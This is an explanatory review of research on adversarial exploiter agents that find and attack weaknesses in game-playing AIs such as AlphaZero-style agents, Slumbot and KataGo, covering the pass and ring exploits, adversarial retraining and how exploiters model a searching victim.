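Timbers and colleagues also ran the exploiter against random play in games too large for an exact calculation. They assumed a best response would win every time. The exploiter scored 99% in full Scotland Yard and 100% in Go, but only 90% in chess. In the preprint, too, it drew about a tenth of its chess games against the random opponent.

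### Texas hold'em

Hold'em is far larger, but exact values exist for some very simple opponents. The next table gives NashConv in two-player limit hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The last column is for local best response (LBR), the older poker method that looks one action ahead and assumes both players will then check or call.

| Opponent | Exact | Exploiter, 2020 | Exploiter, 2022 | LBR |
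|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 1,610 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Acts at random | 8,800 | 8,710 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

LBR did nearly perfectly against the opponent who always calls, because it correctly assumes that this opponent will call. Against the random player, it found only 65% of the possible winnings. Timbers and colleagues attribute this to LBR's short look-ahead, since beating a random player requires planning over several actions.

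Between the two papers, the exploiter's share of the available winnings rose from 69% to 97% against the player who always calls and fell from 99% to 90% against the random player. Timbers and colleagues do not explain either change. The 2020 exploiter missed almost a third of the winnings against the caller, which has no strategy at all, so the same method's failure to beat a much better player may not show that the player is hard to exploit.

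In no-limit hold'em, the 2022 exploiter could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet all its chips. It won 47.9 big blinds per hand against an opponent that called or raised with equal probability. LBR's best result against that opponent was 24.4, and a best response could win at most about 50.

The main poker test was against Slumbot, a strong no-limit program. The exploiter won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the 2016 version, which would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. LBR had won 763 without restrictions and 522 when it could only fold or call. When it had to check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 3,763, or 4,020 with the same four actions as the exploiter.

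Timbers and colleagues correctly emphasise that their exploiter beat the unrestricted LBR without any such hand-tuning, which is a point in favour of a general method. The restricted result is more useful for judging how close the exploiter came to a best response. The exploiter could also have checked and called through the first two rounds, so a best response with its four actions must win at least 4,020. The exploiter therefore won at most 31% of what a best response would.

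The two methods did not face exactly the same program. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, supplied the 2016 data files, and Timbers and colleagues ran them with newer code and a configuration that Jackson thought was the best match. The reliability of the 31% figure therefore depends on how closely this setup reproduced the original program.

### Chess: one success and then nothing

The chess experiment appears only in the preprint. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero agent for 400,000 steps and used copies of its network saved along the way as victims. The exploiter's search sampled the victim's replies from the policy head of the victim's network, while the victim could search before each move.

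The exploiter learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 steps. It could not beat the copy from 100,000 steps, or any later one.

None of these victims was close to AlphaZero's published strength. Timbers and colleagues measured their agent against Stockfish, a chess engine with strength levels from 0 to 20. With search, the agent could beat level 5 but nothing higher. Using only its policy head, it could not beat level 0. The preprint's appendix instead reports 550,000 training steps and an agent "roughly comparable to level 0 Stockfish". The lower rating may refer to the network without search, but the two accounts also give different training lengths.

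The exploiter failed against this victim, but higher levels of Stockfish could hold the victim off, so the victim very likely had weaknesses. Bad luck in one training run is also a poor explanation for the failure, because Timbers and colleagues ran the experiment three times with similar results. However, they did not tune the exploiter for chess. The runs used a lot of compute, with 64 TPUs playing games and 4 more training the network for a day. Apart from bug fixes, they reported the first run in each setting.

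They attribute this to the exploiter never winning at the start, which left it nothing to learn from. If every game is a loss, the value head learns to predict a loss from every position. All moves then have the same average value in the search, so their PUCT scores differ only in the exploration bonus, and the search visits moves roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. Training then pushes the policy head towards those visit proportions, which are roughly the probabilities it already had. Apart from random noise, nothing pushes the exploiter towards better moves.

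A few early wins are enough to break this circle, and the 50,000-step victim was presumably weak enough to lose some early games. Timbers and colleagues suggested first training the exploiter's network on self-play data, instead of starting from random weights, so that it could play some chess before it faced the victim. They did not try this in the preprint, and the only chess opponent in the 2022 paper is the random one.

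### Go in 2020: winning on the final count

The preprint's Go victim was a much stronger player than its chess victim. Timbers and colleagues trained it for 350,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. Using only its policy head, it won every game against two older programs, GNU Go at its highest level and Pachi with 100,000 simulations per move.

The exploiter nevertheless learned to beat the victim reliably, no matter how many simulations the victim used, although it needed considerably more training when the victim searched more. It won by playing until the board was almost full, when both players passed, which ends a game of Go. The victim had predicted a win for itself right up to that point, but the exploiter won on the final count.

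This works because of how computers score Go. Human players first agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that they could not escape capture, and take them off the board. Most Go software skips this step and counts every stone still on the board as alive. If White surrounds an area of ten points with a single dead black stone inside, people would remove the stone and give White all ten points. Under the usual computer rules, Black gets one point for the stone, and White gets nothing for the nine empty points because they border on both colours. White can avoid this by capturing the stone before the game ends, but loses the points by passing too early.

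The victim passed too early. Timbers and colleagues examined the victim's network and found two errors that made each other worse. The policy head gave passing a very low probability, so the search did not explore a pass until the very end of the game. The value head also misjudged the result of passing, predicting 1.0, a certain win, in positions where passing lost.

The victim's search can miss this kind of mistake, even though the exploiter only has to pass in reply to end the game. The search predicts the exploiter's moves with the victim's own policy head, which gives passing a low probability for either player. Suppose the exploiter's pass has a probability of one in a thousand, and all the replies look equally bad for the exploiter. PUCT then divides the visits roughly in proportion to the probabilities, so the search needs about 1,000 simulations through that position before it tries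 the pass once, and a search of 800 simulations would never try it.

More search does not always correct a mistake in time. In one case that Timbers and colleagues describe, the victim's search lowered its estimate for passing to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. The victim still passed, because passing had collected so many visits while it looked like a certain win that it remained the most visited move.

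Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that the victim made such a basic mistake because it had seen boards like these only at the very start of self-play, when both sides were still playing almost at random. As it improved, its games would have stopped reaching such boards, and the network would have forgotten that they were lost. The researchers compare the exploit to a picture of random noise that an image classifier labels as a dog, rather than a picture of a dog that it labels as a car, because the exploiter led the victim into positions that don't arise in normal games.

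They also point out that human players would have removed the dead stones and counted these games as wins for the victim. This matters a great deal for judging whether the victim understands Go as people play it, but less for judging whether self-play produced a robust agent. The victim had to win under the computer's rules, and under those rules it lost games from winning positions.

### Go in 2022: the stronger player was easier to exploit

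For *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues used two new victims, both trained with DeepMind's AlphaZero code. The victims' self-play games used 4,000 third-generation TPUs, according to the paper's appendix. One of the victims also appears in *Student of Games*, where Schmid and colleagues trained it for the full 800,000 steps.

The two victims differed in how their value heads learned. The first, AlphaZero MSE, followed the original recipe and learned from final results. The second, AlphaZero TD25, learned mostly from its own later predictions. The training target for a position was the value that the network predicted 25 steps further on:

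- MSE target for position t: the final result z
- TD25 target for position t: the prediction v for position t + 25, or z if the game ends sooner

The second method (TD stands for "temporal difference") is common in reinforcement learning. A blunder 200 moves later can decide a Go game, so the final result is a noisy measure of how good an early position was. A prediction from 25 steps later is less noisy, but it can be wrong.

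TD25 was clearly the better player. In matches between the two, MSE won only 23.25% of the games. This corresponds to a gap of 207 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which player i's expected score against player j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected score of i = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

With a difference of 207 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 23.3%. In the appendix, MSE has a rating of 2,099, on a scale that comes from matches against other Go programs. TD25's rating of 2,306 is that figure plus the 207 points.

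Timbers and colleagues then trained an exploiter against each victim, with the victims using their normal 800 simulations per move. By the end of training, the exploiter won about 20% of its games against MSE and about 40% against TD25, even though TD25 was the better player.

Developers would normally choose between the two training methods by having the agents play each other and keeping the winner. Here that would have selected TD25, which lost more often to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Timbers and colleagues conclude that developers should look at both measures and decide how much the worst case matters. If outsiders have little access to an agent, for example, it may be unrealistic to expect anyone to train against it at this scale.

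The paper does not explain why TD25 was easier to exploit. One possibility is that TD25 corrects mistakes more slowly. If the network wrongly evaluates a certain kind of position as won, and then loses a game from there, the MSE method corrects its predictions for the whole game at once. TD25 uses the real result only for the last 25 positions and trains earlier ones on the network's own predictions, so the correction takes many games to reach them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these agents.

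Both win rates are lower bounds, measured with an exploiter that trained for a fixed 100,000 steps. That exploiter won more often against TD25, but this does not show that TD25 has more or worse flaws, since a better exploiter might beat both victims nearly every time.

### Training against stronger and stronger versions

The last Go experiment suggests that the 20% and 40% were far too low. An AlphaZero agent gets weaker when it runs fewer simulations, so Timbers and colleagues could make easier versions of the same victim without training a new one. They first trained the exploiter against a victim that ran one simulation per move, then continued training from the resulting weights as they raised the victim's simulations to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800.

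This curriculum lets the exploiter win some games from the beginning, which avoids the problem that stopped it in chess. According to the 2022 paper, the curriculum raised the results to "around 90%".

It isn't clear what the 90% refers to. Timbers and colleagues do not say in the text which stage or which of the two victims they mean, and a reader would naturally assume it is the result against the full 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues, who later attacked KataGo, read the graph of the same experiment as showing 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 simulations. A victim with one simulation plays more or less straight from its policy head, so on this reading the 90% would belong to the first stage and the 65% to the last.

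For the victim at full strength, 65% is the safer figure to quote. Both readings of the graph are well above what the exploiter achieved without the curriculum, so it did better with staged training whichever reading is correct. Some of the improvement could come from extra training, since the exploiter went through seven stages instead of one.

Unlike the preprint, the 2022 paper also includes no example games or analysis of how the exploiter won. Its appendix specifies only that the games followed the same rules as AlphaZero's. It is therefore unclear whether the new exploiter found real tactical weaknesses in two very strong Go players or again learned to leave dead stones on the board and wait for the victim to pass.

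## What did the same approach find against the superhuman Go program KataGo?

Wang and colleagues trained two main exploiters against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The first got the victim to pass too early and lose on the final count, nearly the same mistake that DeepMind's 2020 exploiter had found. The researchers then patched the victim to prevent this and trained the second exploiter, which found a more serious weakness in how the network judges whether a group of stones is safe. KataGo's developer began retraining the program against this attack in December 2022, but later exploiters have beaten the retrained networks too.

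KataGo follows the AlphaZero recipe, with some additions that make training more efficient. David Wu published it in 2019, and volunteers have since contributed computing power to its training. Wang and colleagues mainly attacked the strongest KataGo network available in mid-2022. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and, above about 128 visits, better than any human. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97%.

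### The pass-adversary

The first exploiter, called the pass-adversary, trained only against victims without search. Its best version won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the no-search victim.

In a typical game, the pass-adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones that humans would consider dead across the much larger area that the victim controls. The victim, apparently far ahead, passes, and the adversary passes too. KataGo was playing under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go that has no step where players agree on which stones are dead. The adversary's corner therefore counts in full, while the victim gets nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones.

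Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. The victim passed and lost in 247 of them, and in the other three it kept playing and won. After the victim's last move, its value head always gave it a winning probability above 99.5%. The network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but the victim was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

The exploiter's much smaller network evaluated the same positions well. Its root-mean-square error in predicting the final margin was about 2 points, compared with about 223 for the victim (mean squared errors of 3.18 and 49,742). Neural networks can therefore learn to evaluate such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the victim failed because its self-play games had looked very different.

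A much simpler program, which placed stones at random around the outer edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against the no-search victim. But simple programs like this one usually won only because of komi, the 6.5 points that White gets as compensation for moving second, and they almost never won as Black. The pass-adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

Even a little search protected the victim from the pass-adversary. With 8 visits per move, it lost only 15.3% of its games, and at 32 or more the exploit no longer worked.

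### Did KataGo really lose those games?

Some Go players objected that the pass-adversary had exploited a scoring convention, since KataGo would have won easily under human scoring. KataGo has features for playing under human conventions, including an option that encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over. Perhaps it passed because it had learned, or had been set up, to play like a person.

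Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched these options off. Most of their games used a KataGo command that doesn't support them. KataGo's training did vary the rules from game to game, but the network receives the rules as input, so it could have learned to adjust. The rules in these matches were also at least as common in training as any other set. Wu estimated their share at "a few %" of the training data, or as much as 20% counting rule sets that differ only in irrelevant ways. Since KataGo had played about 57 million training games, even 3% would be 1.7 million games.

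KataGo had the correct rules as input and still predicted a win by more than 100 points in games it was about to lose, which counters the claim that it was following different rules. As in DeepMind's 2020 experiment, though, the losses are weak evidence of how well the victim plays under human rules. This dispute does not apply to the second exploiter because it wins by capturing stones, which counts under any rules.

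### A patch that worked

To stop the early passes, Wang and colleagues added a rule to the victim's program based on pass-alive groups, which the opponent could never capture even if their owner passed every turn. The patched victim may pass only when it has no legal moves outside territory enclosed by such groups. It also may not play inside that territory, where it could fill in its own space and lose the group.

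The pass-adversary lost every game against the patched victim (1,000 games according to the paper's main text, 1,600 according to an appendix). The patch hardly affected the victim's general strength. The patched victim won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The patch did create a new weakness. In a position called a seki, opposing groups share a few empty points, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave the area alone, but the patched victim may have to play there because it can't pass. In one example, the original victim passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version moves into the seki and loses by 25.5. Another exploiter, trained from different initial weights, learned to win this way but lost to the unpatched victim.

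### The cyclic-adversary

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched victim, starting with early, weak versions of KataGo and gradually increasing the victim's search. This produced the cyclic-adversary, which used 600 visits per move in the following tests.

| Victim's visits per move | Patched? | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
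| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The cyclic-adversary did as well without the patch as with it, so it wasn't exploiting the patch. At 4,096 visits, the victim is far stronger than any human. The victim still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

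The last two results are less precise because they come from only 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from 57% to 84%, so the difference between them could be due to chance. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues split the victim's search into 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million, which tends to make a search weaker for the same number of visits.

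### How the exploiter captures a ring

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

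The cyclic-adversary gets the victim to build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. Unless the ring has two eyes, the victim must break out, connect to a safe group or capture the stones inside before the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures all of it.

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game against a victim with 1,600 visits. The exploiter, playing White, made poor moves from the start, and the victim estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the exploiter began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which a normal player would consider dead. It played most of its other moves near the edges, so the victim gained control of the centre. The expert suspects that this strength in the centre made the victim more likely to ignore later moves there.

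From move 74, the exploiter used its "dead" stones to help surround the victim's stones in the top left. Over more than a hundred moves, the victim's group there grew into a closed loop with no connection to its other groups. Until White played move 189, the victim could still have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move, but the victim played elsewhere. It had no chance of catching up in the remaining 109 moves.

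In most games, the victim's value head predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often one move before, and then switches to predicting a loss. In one game, its prediction swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272 during a ko fight, where the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The exploiter's predictions change more slowly and are less confident. The victim's overconfidence helps explain why it doesn't defend the ring. If the value head already rates the ring as safe, a move that saves it doesn't appear to improve the position.

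The exploiter made a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, even in the ten of its losses that the expert examined. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring, in some cases because its search modeled the victim as playing without search. In the other six, the victim broke through the surrounding stones. Those moves may not show that the victim had detected the danger, because most would also have been normal ways to finish a game with a large lead.

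The exploit also needs space. On boards smaller than 12×12, the cyclic-adversary didn't build rings and didn't win.

### Why would a superhuman program misjudge a ring?

KataGo's network was convolutional, which means each layer updates a point mainly from the points around it. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information along the stones through many layers. Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that the network can't detect when this information has gone all the way around a ring, so it counts the same liberties more than once. It might count eight or twelve liberties for a ring that has four, and a group with that many would normally be very safe.

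In a comment on the online post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. Wu also explained why training had not corrected the error. Notable cases of ring-shaped groups come up only once every few years in top professional play, so a simple way of counting liberties would work more than 99.9% of the time. Self-play would therefore do little to teach the network a more complicated method.

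Experiments on the network support the idea that the ring itself causes the mistake. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour of one or two stones, choosing changes that barely affected the score, the groups' liberties or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the clearest difference was in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26, and retraining on ring positions changed the same channels. This shows where the error is visible, but it doesn't prove that the network counts liberties twice.

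### KataGo's retraining and the exploiter's return

In mid-December 2022, Wu began adversarial training of KataGo, which means training it on examples of the attack. About 0.08% of self-play games started from ring positions in which the exploit was already under way. Wu selected these positions from the cyclic-adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties.

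The old exploiter gradually stopped working. It had won all 50 games against the last 60-block network from before the change, with the network using 200 visits. Against a 60-block network from May 2023, it won 5.9% of games when the network didn't search, and none of 400 when the network used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the exploiter against the retrained networks. Its win rate against the May 2023 network rose to 47% at 4,096 visits (400 games) and 17.5% at 100,000 visits (only 40 games). It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring now formed near the middle of one side instead of in a corner. This training reduced its win rate against the original victim at 4,096 visits from 97.3% to 56%.

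The retraining therefore taught KataGo to counter one version of the exploit, but a modified version still worked. It also made KataGo harder to exploit, since the new exploiter improved more slowly with additional training than the original had. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make an attack require too much compute to be practical. Their own training run ended because of a conference deadline, while the exploiter was still improving.

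### Later networks, more rounds of training and a new architecture

Tseng, McLean and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original exploit, tested further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained a new exploiter against each victim, using the same search and again giving the exploiter 600 visits per move. The table shows their best results against each victim at high visits, along with the earlier result for May 2023.

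| Victim | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at the highest visits shown |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 35% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | — | 78% at 65,536 |

The December 2023 network had trained on ring positions for a year. The exploiter won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The 35% in the table comes from a later exploiter trained against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of exploit, in which the victim gives away two stones for no reason, but it worked less well against a victim that searched a lot.

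In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new exploits to KataGo's training. The ring exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another exploiter, which learned to make larger, longer rings. It won 75% of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

These larger rings also worked against older KataGo networks, so the weakness existed before the February update, which did not remove it. Each exploiter had a different amount and order of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that KataGo was getting worse. The newer networks seem to have improved on the original victim. The 2022 network lost 72% of its games with ten million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% with about 1/150 as many.

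Wu had added new positions only after someone found an exploit. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed up this cycle by training the victim and the exploiter alternately. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest in self-play. They then froze the victim and trained the exploiter to beat it.

In each round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the exploiter it was training on. With enough search, it could also beat the earlier exploiters. But after the last round of defence, the next exploiter won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The victim had also become weaker at normal Go. The original 2022 network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

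Every exploiter in this sequence captured a ring, but the rings differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside them. People find these differences minor, and an amateur can defend against all of these rings by capturing the stones inside in time. The victim, however, learned to handle only the kinds of ring it had seen and still misjudged new ones.

For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. They trained this Go program from scratch and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

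The original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had never trained against such a network. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. So the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. This result better fits the other part of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in self-play, because the transformer trained only on self-play. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

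Some evidence suggests that architecture affects robustness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. According to Tseng and colleagues, this made the network more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. On September 15, 2026, its training site said that training with the new transformer models was fast and healthy, but that the models were probably still weaker than they should be. AI Sensei, a company that offers computer analysis of Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network gives significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

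The 2022 victim was already superhuman when it lost to the cyclic-adversary, so stronger play in ordinary games doesn't show that the ring exploit has stopped working. The strongest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began to release that month. Their transformer played much worse than KataGo and had no special training on rings, so its 78% loss rate may be a poor guide to the new networks. To find out whether those networks are safer, someone would have to freeze one and train a new exploiter against it.

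## How much do search and the model of the victim contribute?

An exploiter's search has to predict the victim's next move. The victim's policy head can do this with little compute, but it predicts what the victim would play without search. If the victim does search, some of these predictions are wrong, and in one experiment the exploiter lost most of its wins because of these errors. With enough training against the actual searching victim, an exploiter can still win nearly every game. The exploiter's own search also helps, but visits beyond the first few hundred add no further benefit.

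### Four ways to predict the victim's moves

Wang and colleagues describe four versions of A-MCTS, which differ only in how the search chooses a move at the victim's turns.

| Version | Source of the victim's move | Access it needs | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | The victim's policy head | Network outputs | One network evaluation |
| A-MCTS-S++ | The policy head, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board | Network outputs | Up to eight evaluations |
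| A-MCTS-R | A complete search by a simulated victim | Network outputs and search settings | As many visits as the simulated victim runs |
| A-MCTS-VM (proposed) | A copy of the victim, trained to predict its moves | The victim's weights | One evaluation, plus the training of the copy |

A-MCTS-S++ corrects a small inaccuracy. A Go position has the same best moves after a rotation or a mirror reflection, but a neural network's output can change slightly. When KataGo plays without search, it therefore evaluates several versions of the board and averages the results:

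average policy = (1/|G|) · Σ g⁻¹(π(g(x)))

G is a random selection from the eight rotations and reflections of a square, each g in G transforms the board x, π is the policy head, and g⁻¹ reverses the transformation on the resulting probabilities. KataGo also averages in this way for the starting position of each search. A-MCTS-S skips the averaging to save computation.

This saves a lot of computation because predictions already take up most of what the exploiter uses. Tseng and colleagues note that roughly half of the exploiter's 600 visits call the victim's network and the rest call its own. The strongest victim's network is so much larger that it accounts for around 98% of the exploiter's computation. Using up to eight evaluations per prediction would multiply nearly all of that computation by up to eight.

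A-MCTS-R simulates the victim with a new search each time the exploiter's search reaches a victim's turn. If the simulated victim has the same settings and number of visits as the real one, the model is perfect, but it can still predict the wrong move because the victim's search is partly random. For a victim with 4,096 visits, making 300 predictions per exploiter move would take about 1.2 million simulated visits, and a training run contains millions of moves.

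A-MCTS-VM would avoid this drawback. It would further train a copy of the victim's network on the moves the victim plays against the exploiter, so that the copy could learn what the victim tends to choose after searching, in the unusual positions the exploiter creates. Making the copy requires the victim's weights, which the other versions don't need. An imitator could start from random weights instead, but Wang and colleagues expected that to take a very large number of examples. Earlier researchers had needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate players in continuous control tasks, and Go is more complex. Wang and colleagues list A-MCTS-VM as future work and report no test of it.

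### When the victim searches and the model does not

In the earlier example, the exploiter could play a safe move that wins half the time, or set a trap that wins only if the victim blunders. The policy head gave the blunder a probability of 80%. Suppose the victim now searches before it replies, which cuts the blunder rate to 30%. The two models value the trap differently:

- A-MCTS-S: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
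- A-MCTS-R: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The safe move is worth 0.5, so A-MCTS-S sets the trap and wins 30% of its games, while A-MCTS-R plays safe and wins 50%. Running A-MCTS-S for longer would not help, because its average value for the trap would still converge to 0.8.

The error can also make an exploiter too slow. The cyclic-adversary sometimes missed a chance to capture a ring because its search predicted that the victim would not defend, so the capture did not seem urgent. Wang and colleagues found that A-MCTS-R chose the right move in such cases.

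Wang and colleagues measured the effect of mispredicting the victim's moves most clearly with the pass-adversary, the exploiter that gets KataGo to pass too early. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits per move, it won all 160 test games against a victim without search, but only 15.3% of games against one using 8 visits per move. Switching the exploiter's search to A-MCTS-R, without retraining its network, raised the win rate against the 8-visit victim to 87.8%. Most of the exploiter's losses to that victim therefore came from poor predictions, since the same network could beat it with a better model of its play.

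Giving A-MCTS-S more visits against the 8-visit victim did not raise its win rate. A-MCTS-R's better model of the victim also soon stopped helping, and it won only 8% of games against a victim with 16 visits. However, the exploiter's network had never trained against a searching victim, so its move suggestions and value estimates were adapted to a victim that plays without search. A newly trained exploiter might have done better.

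The benefit of a better model of the victim depended on how far the cyclic-adversary's training had progressed. Wang and colleagues tested an older version that had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. Using 200 visits of its own, it won every game with A-MCTS-R but fewer with A-MCTS-S++. The final version had trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits. It did so well with A-MCTS-S that A-MCTS-R brought no improvement against victims with up to 128 visits.

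This last comparison could show little benefit because the exploiter was already winning nearly every game. A-MCTS-R would be more useful against victims that search much more, but a full simulation required too much compute to test against those victims.

### Simulating only part of the victim's search

An option that takes less compute is to simulate a victim that searches less than the real one. Wang and colleagues examined 50 games between the cyclic-adversary and a victim with a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine. In five of those, it had surrounded a ring and held a winning position, then made a mistake that let the victim break out.

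Wang and colleagues took the last winning position from each of these five games and let A-MCTS-R choose the exploiter's move, with different amounts of simulated victim search.

| Simulated victim visits | Positions in which the exploiter found a winning move |
|---|---|
| No search | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

Ten simulated visits were enough to correct two of the mistakes, although the real victim used a million. This is probably because the policy head assigns low probabilities to some defensive moves that even a short search rates highly.

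Wang and colleagues estimate that simulating the victim's search with 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits (600 × 100) to each of the exploiter's moves, or 6% of the visits the victim uses for one of its own moves. Simulating the victim's full search would add as many as 600 million visits per move.

If the three positions solved at this level had all become wins, the exploiter would have won 44 of the 50 games instead of 41. But the test covered only positions that the exploiter had misplayed, so it could not show whether the new model would turn any of the exploiter's wins into losses. Whole matches are better evidence, and Wang and colleagues also ran a less trained exploiter, with 128 visits, against a victim with 8,192. Its win rate tended to rise with the amount of simulated search, but unevenly, and they played only 48 games at each setting. They recommend partial simulation, both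 in training and in test games, for future attacks on victims that search a lot.

### Why a no-search model can still beat a searching victim

The cyclic-adversary trained with A-MCTS-S throughout, so its model of the victim was wrong once its victims began to search. It still won more than 95% of its games against victims using 4,096 visits. The Go exploiter in the 2020 preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* also learned to win despite the same mismatch.

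This works because the exploiter's value head learns from games against the real, searching victim. In the example where the victim blunders 30% of the time, an exploiter that always sets the trap wins 30% of those games, so the value head learns to predict a 30% chance of winning from the position just before the trap. If a search begins several moves earlier and its simulations end at that position, they return the learned 30% instead of the model's 80%. If another line of play offers a 50% chance, the exploiter will choose it.

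The value head does not fix the decision at the trap. If the exploiter reaches that position, its search will look past the victim's reply, arrive at 0.8 again, and set the trap. The position would be worth 50% to an exploiter that played the safe move, but this exploiter plays it badly and so learns to avoid it. A wrong model is therefore most harmful when the victim's decisive reply is only a move or two away. This fits the lost games above, in which the exploiter was about to capture a ring and let it escape.

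The model also doesn't have to predict every move correctly. To capture a ring, the exploiter only needs to predict that the victim will fail to save it. The victim's policy head and full search may pick different moves, but if neither move saves the ring, the difference hardly matters.

Training against searching victims also seems to have taught the exploiter to set deeper traps. A Go expert on Wang's team counted the moves between the victim's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 wins by an older exploiter against a victim with much less search, and 8.4 in 25 wins by the final exploiter against a victim with ten million visits. The victim has to look further ahead to notice the longer traps in time. Some of the difference could arise because a victim that searches deeply escapes the shorter traps, leaving only the longer ones among the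 exploiter's wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small, since the exploiter won about three quarters of its games at ten million visits.

### Is the victim harder to beat, or only harder to predict?

An exploiter usually wins less often when its victim searches more, but its model of the victim also becomes less accurate, so the lower win rate may not mean that the victim is more robust. The pass-adversary won 15.3% of its games against an 8-visit victim. Without a repeat of the test using A-MCTS-R, that result would have greatly exaggerated how well 8 visits protect KataGo.

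Wang and colleagues name two further complications. A victim with more search differs more from the opponents that the exploiter trained against. It might also build fewer rings for some unrelated reason, which would protect it from the exploit even if it were no better at judging them.

To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues tested the victim without an exploiter. The Go expert chose ten games that a victim with 1,600 visits had lost to an older cyclic-adversary, and found the last position in each from which the victim could still have won. With 5,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of these ten positions. This rose to five with 50,000 visits, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

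This test doesn't depend on predicting the victim, so search does help KataGo avoid these mistakes. But the expert hand-picked only ten positions, preferring ones with clearly right and wrong moves, so the test is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

### Using the model only as a suggestion

Another way to deal with an imperfect model is to rely on it less. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) uses the opponent's move probabilities only to guide which replies the search tries first. It extends Expert Iteration (ExIt), a training method similar to AlphaZero's.

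ExIt uses its own policy head to suggest moves for both players. At the opponent's turns, BRExIt replaces those suggestions with the opponent's probabilities, P_opp, and otherwise keeps the PUCT rule:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P_opp(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of reply a from the opponent's point of view. At first the bonus on the right dominates, so the search follows the replies that the opponent is likely to play. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and Q dominates, so the search concentrates on the best reply, even if this opponent would rarely play it.

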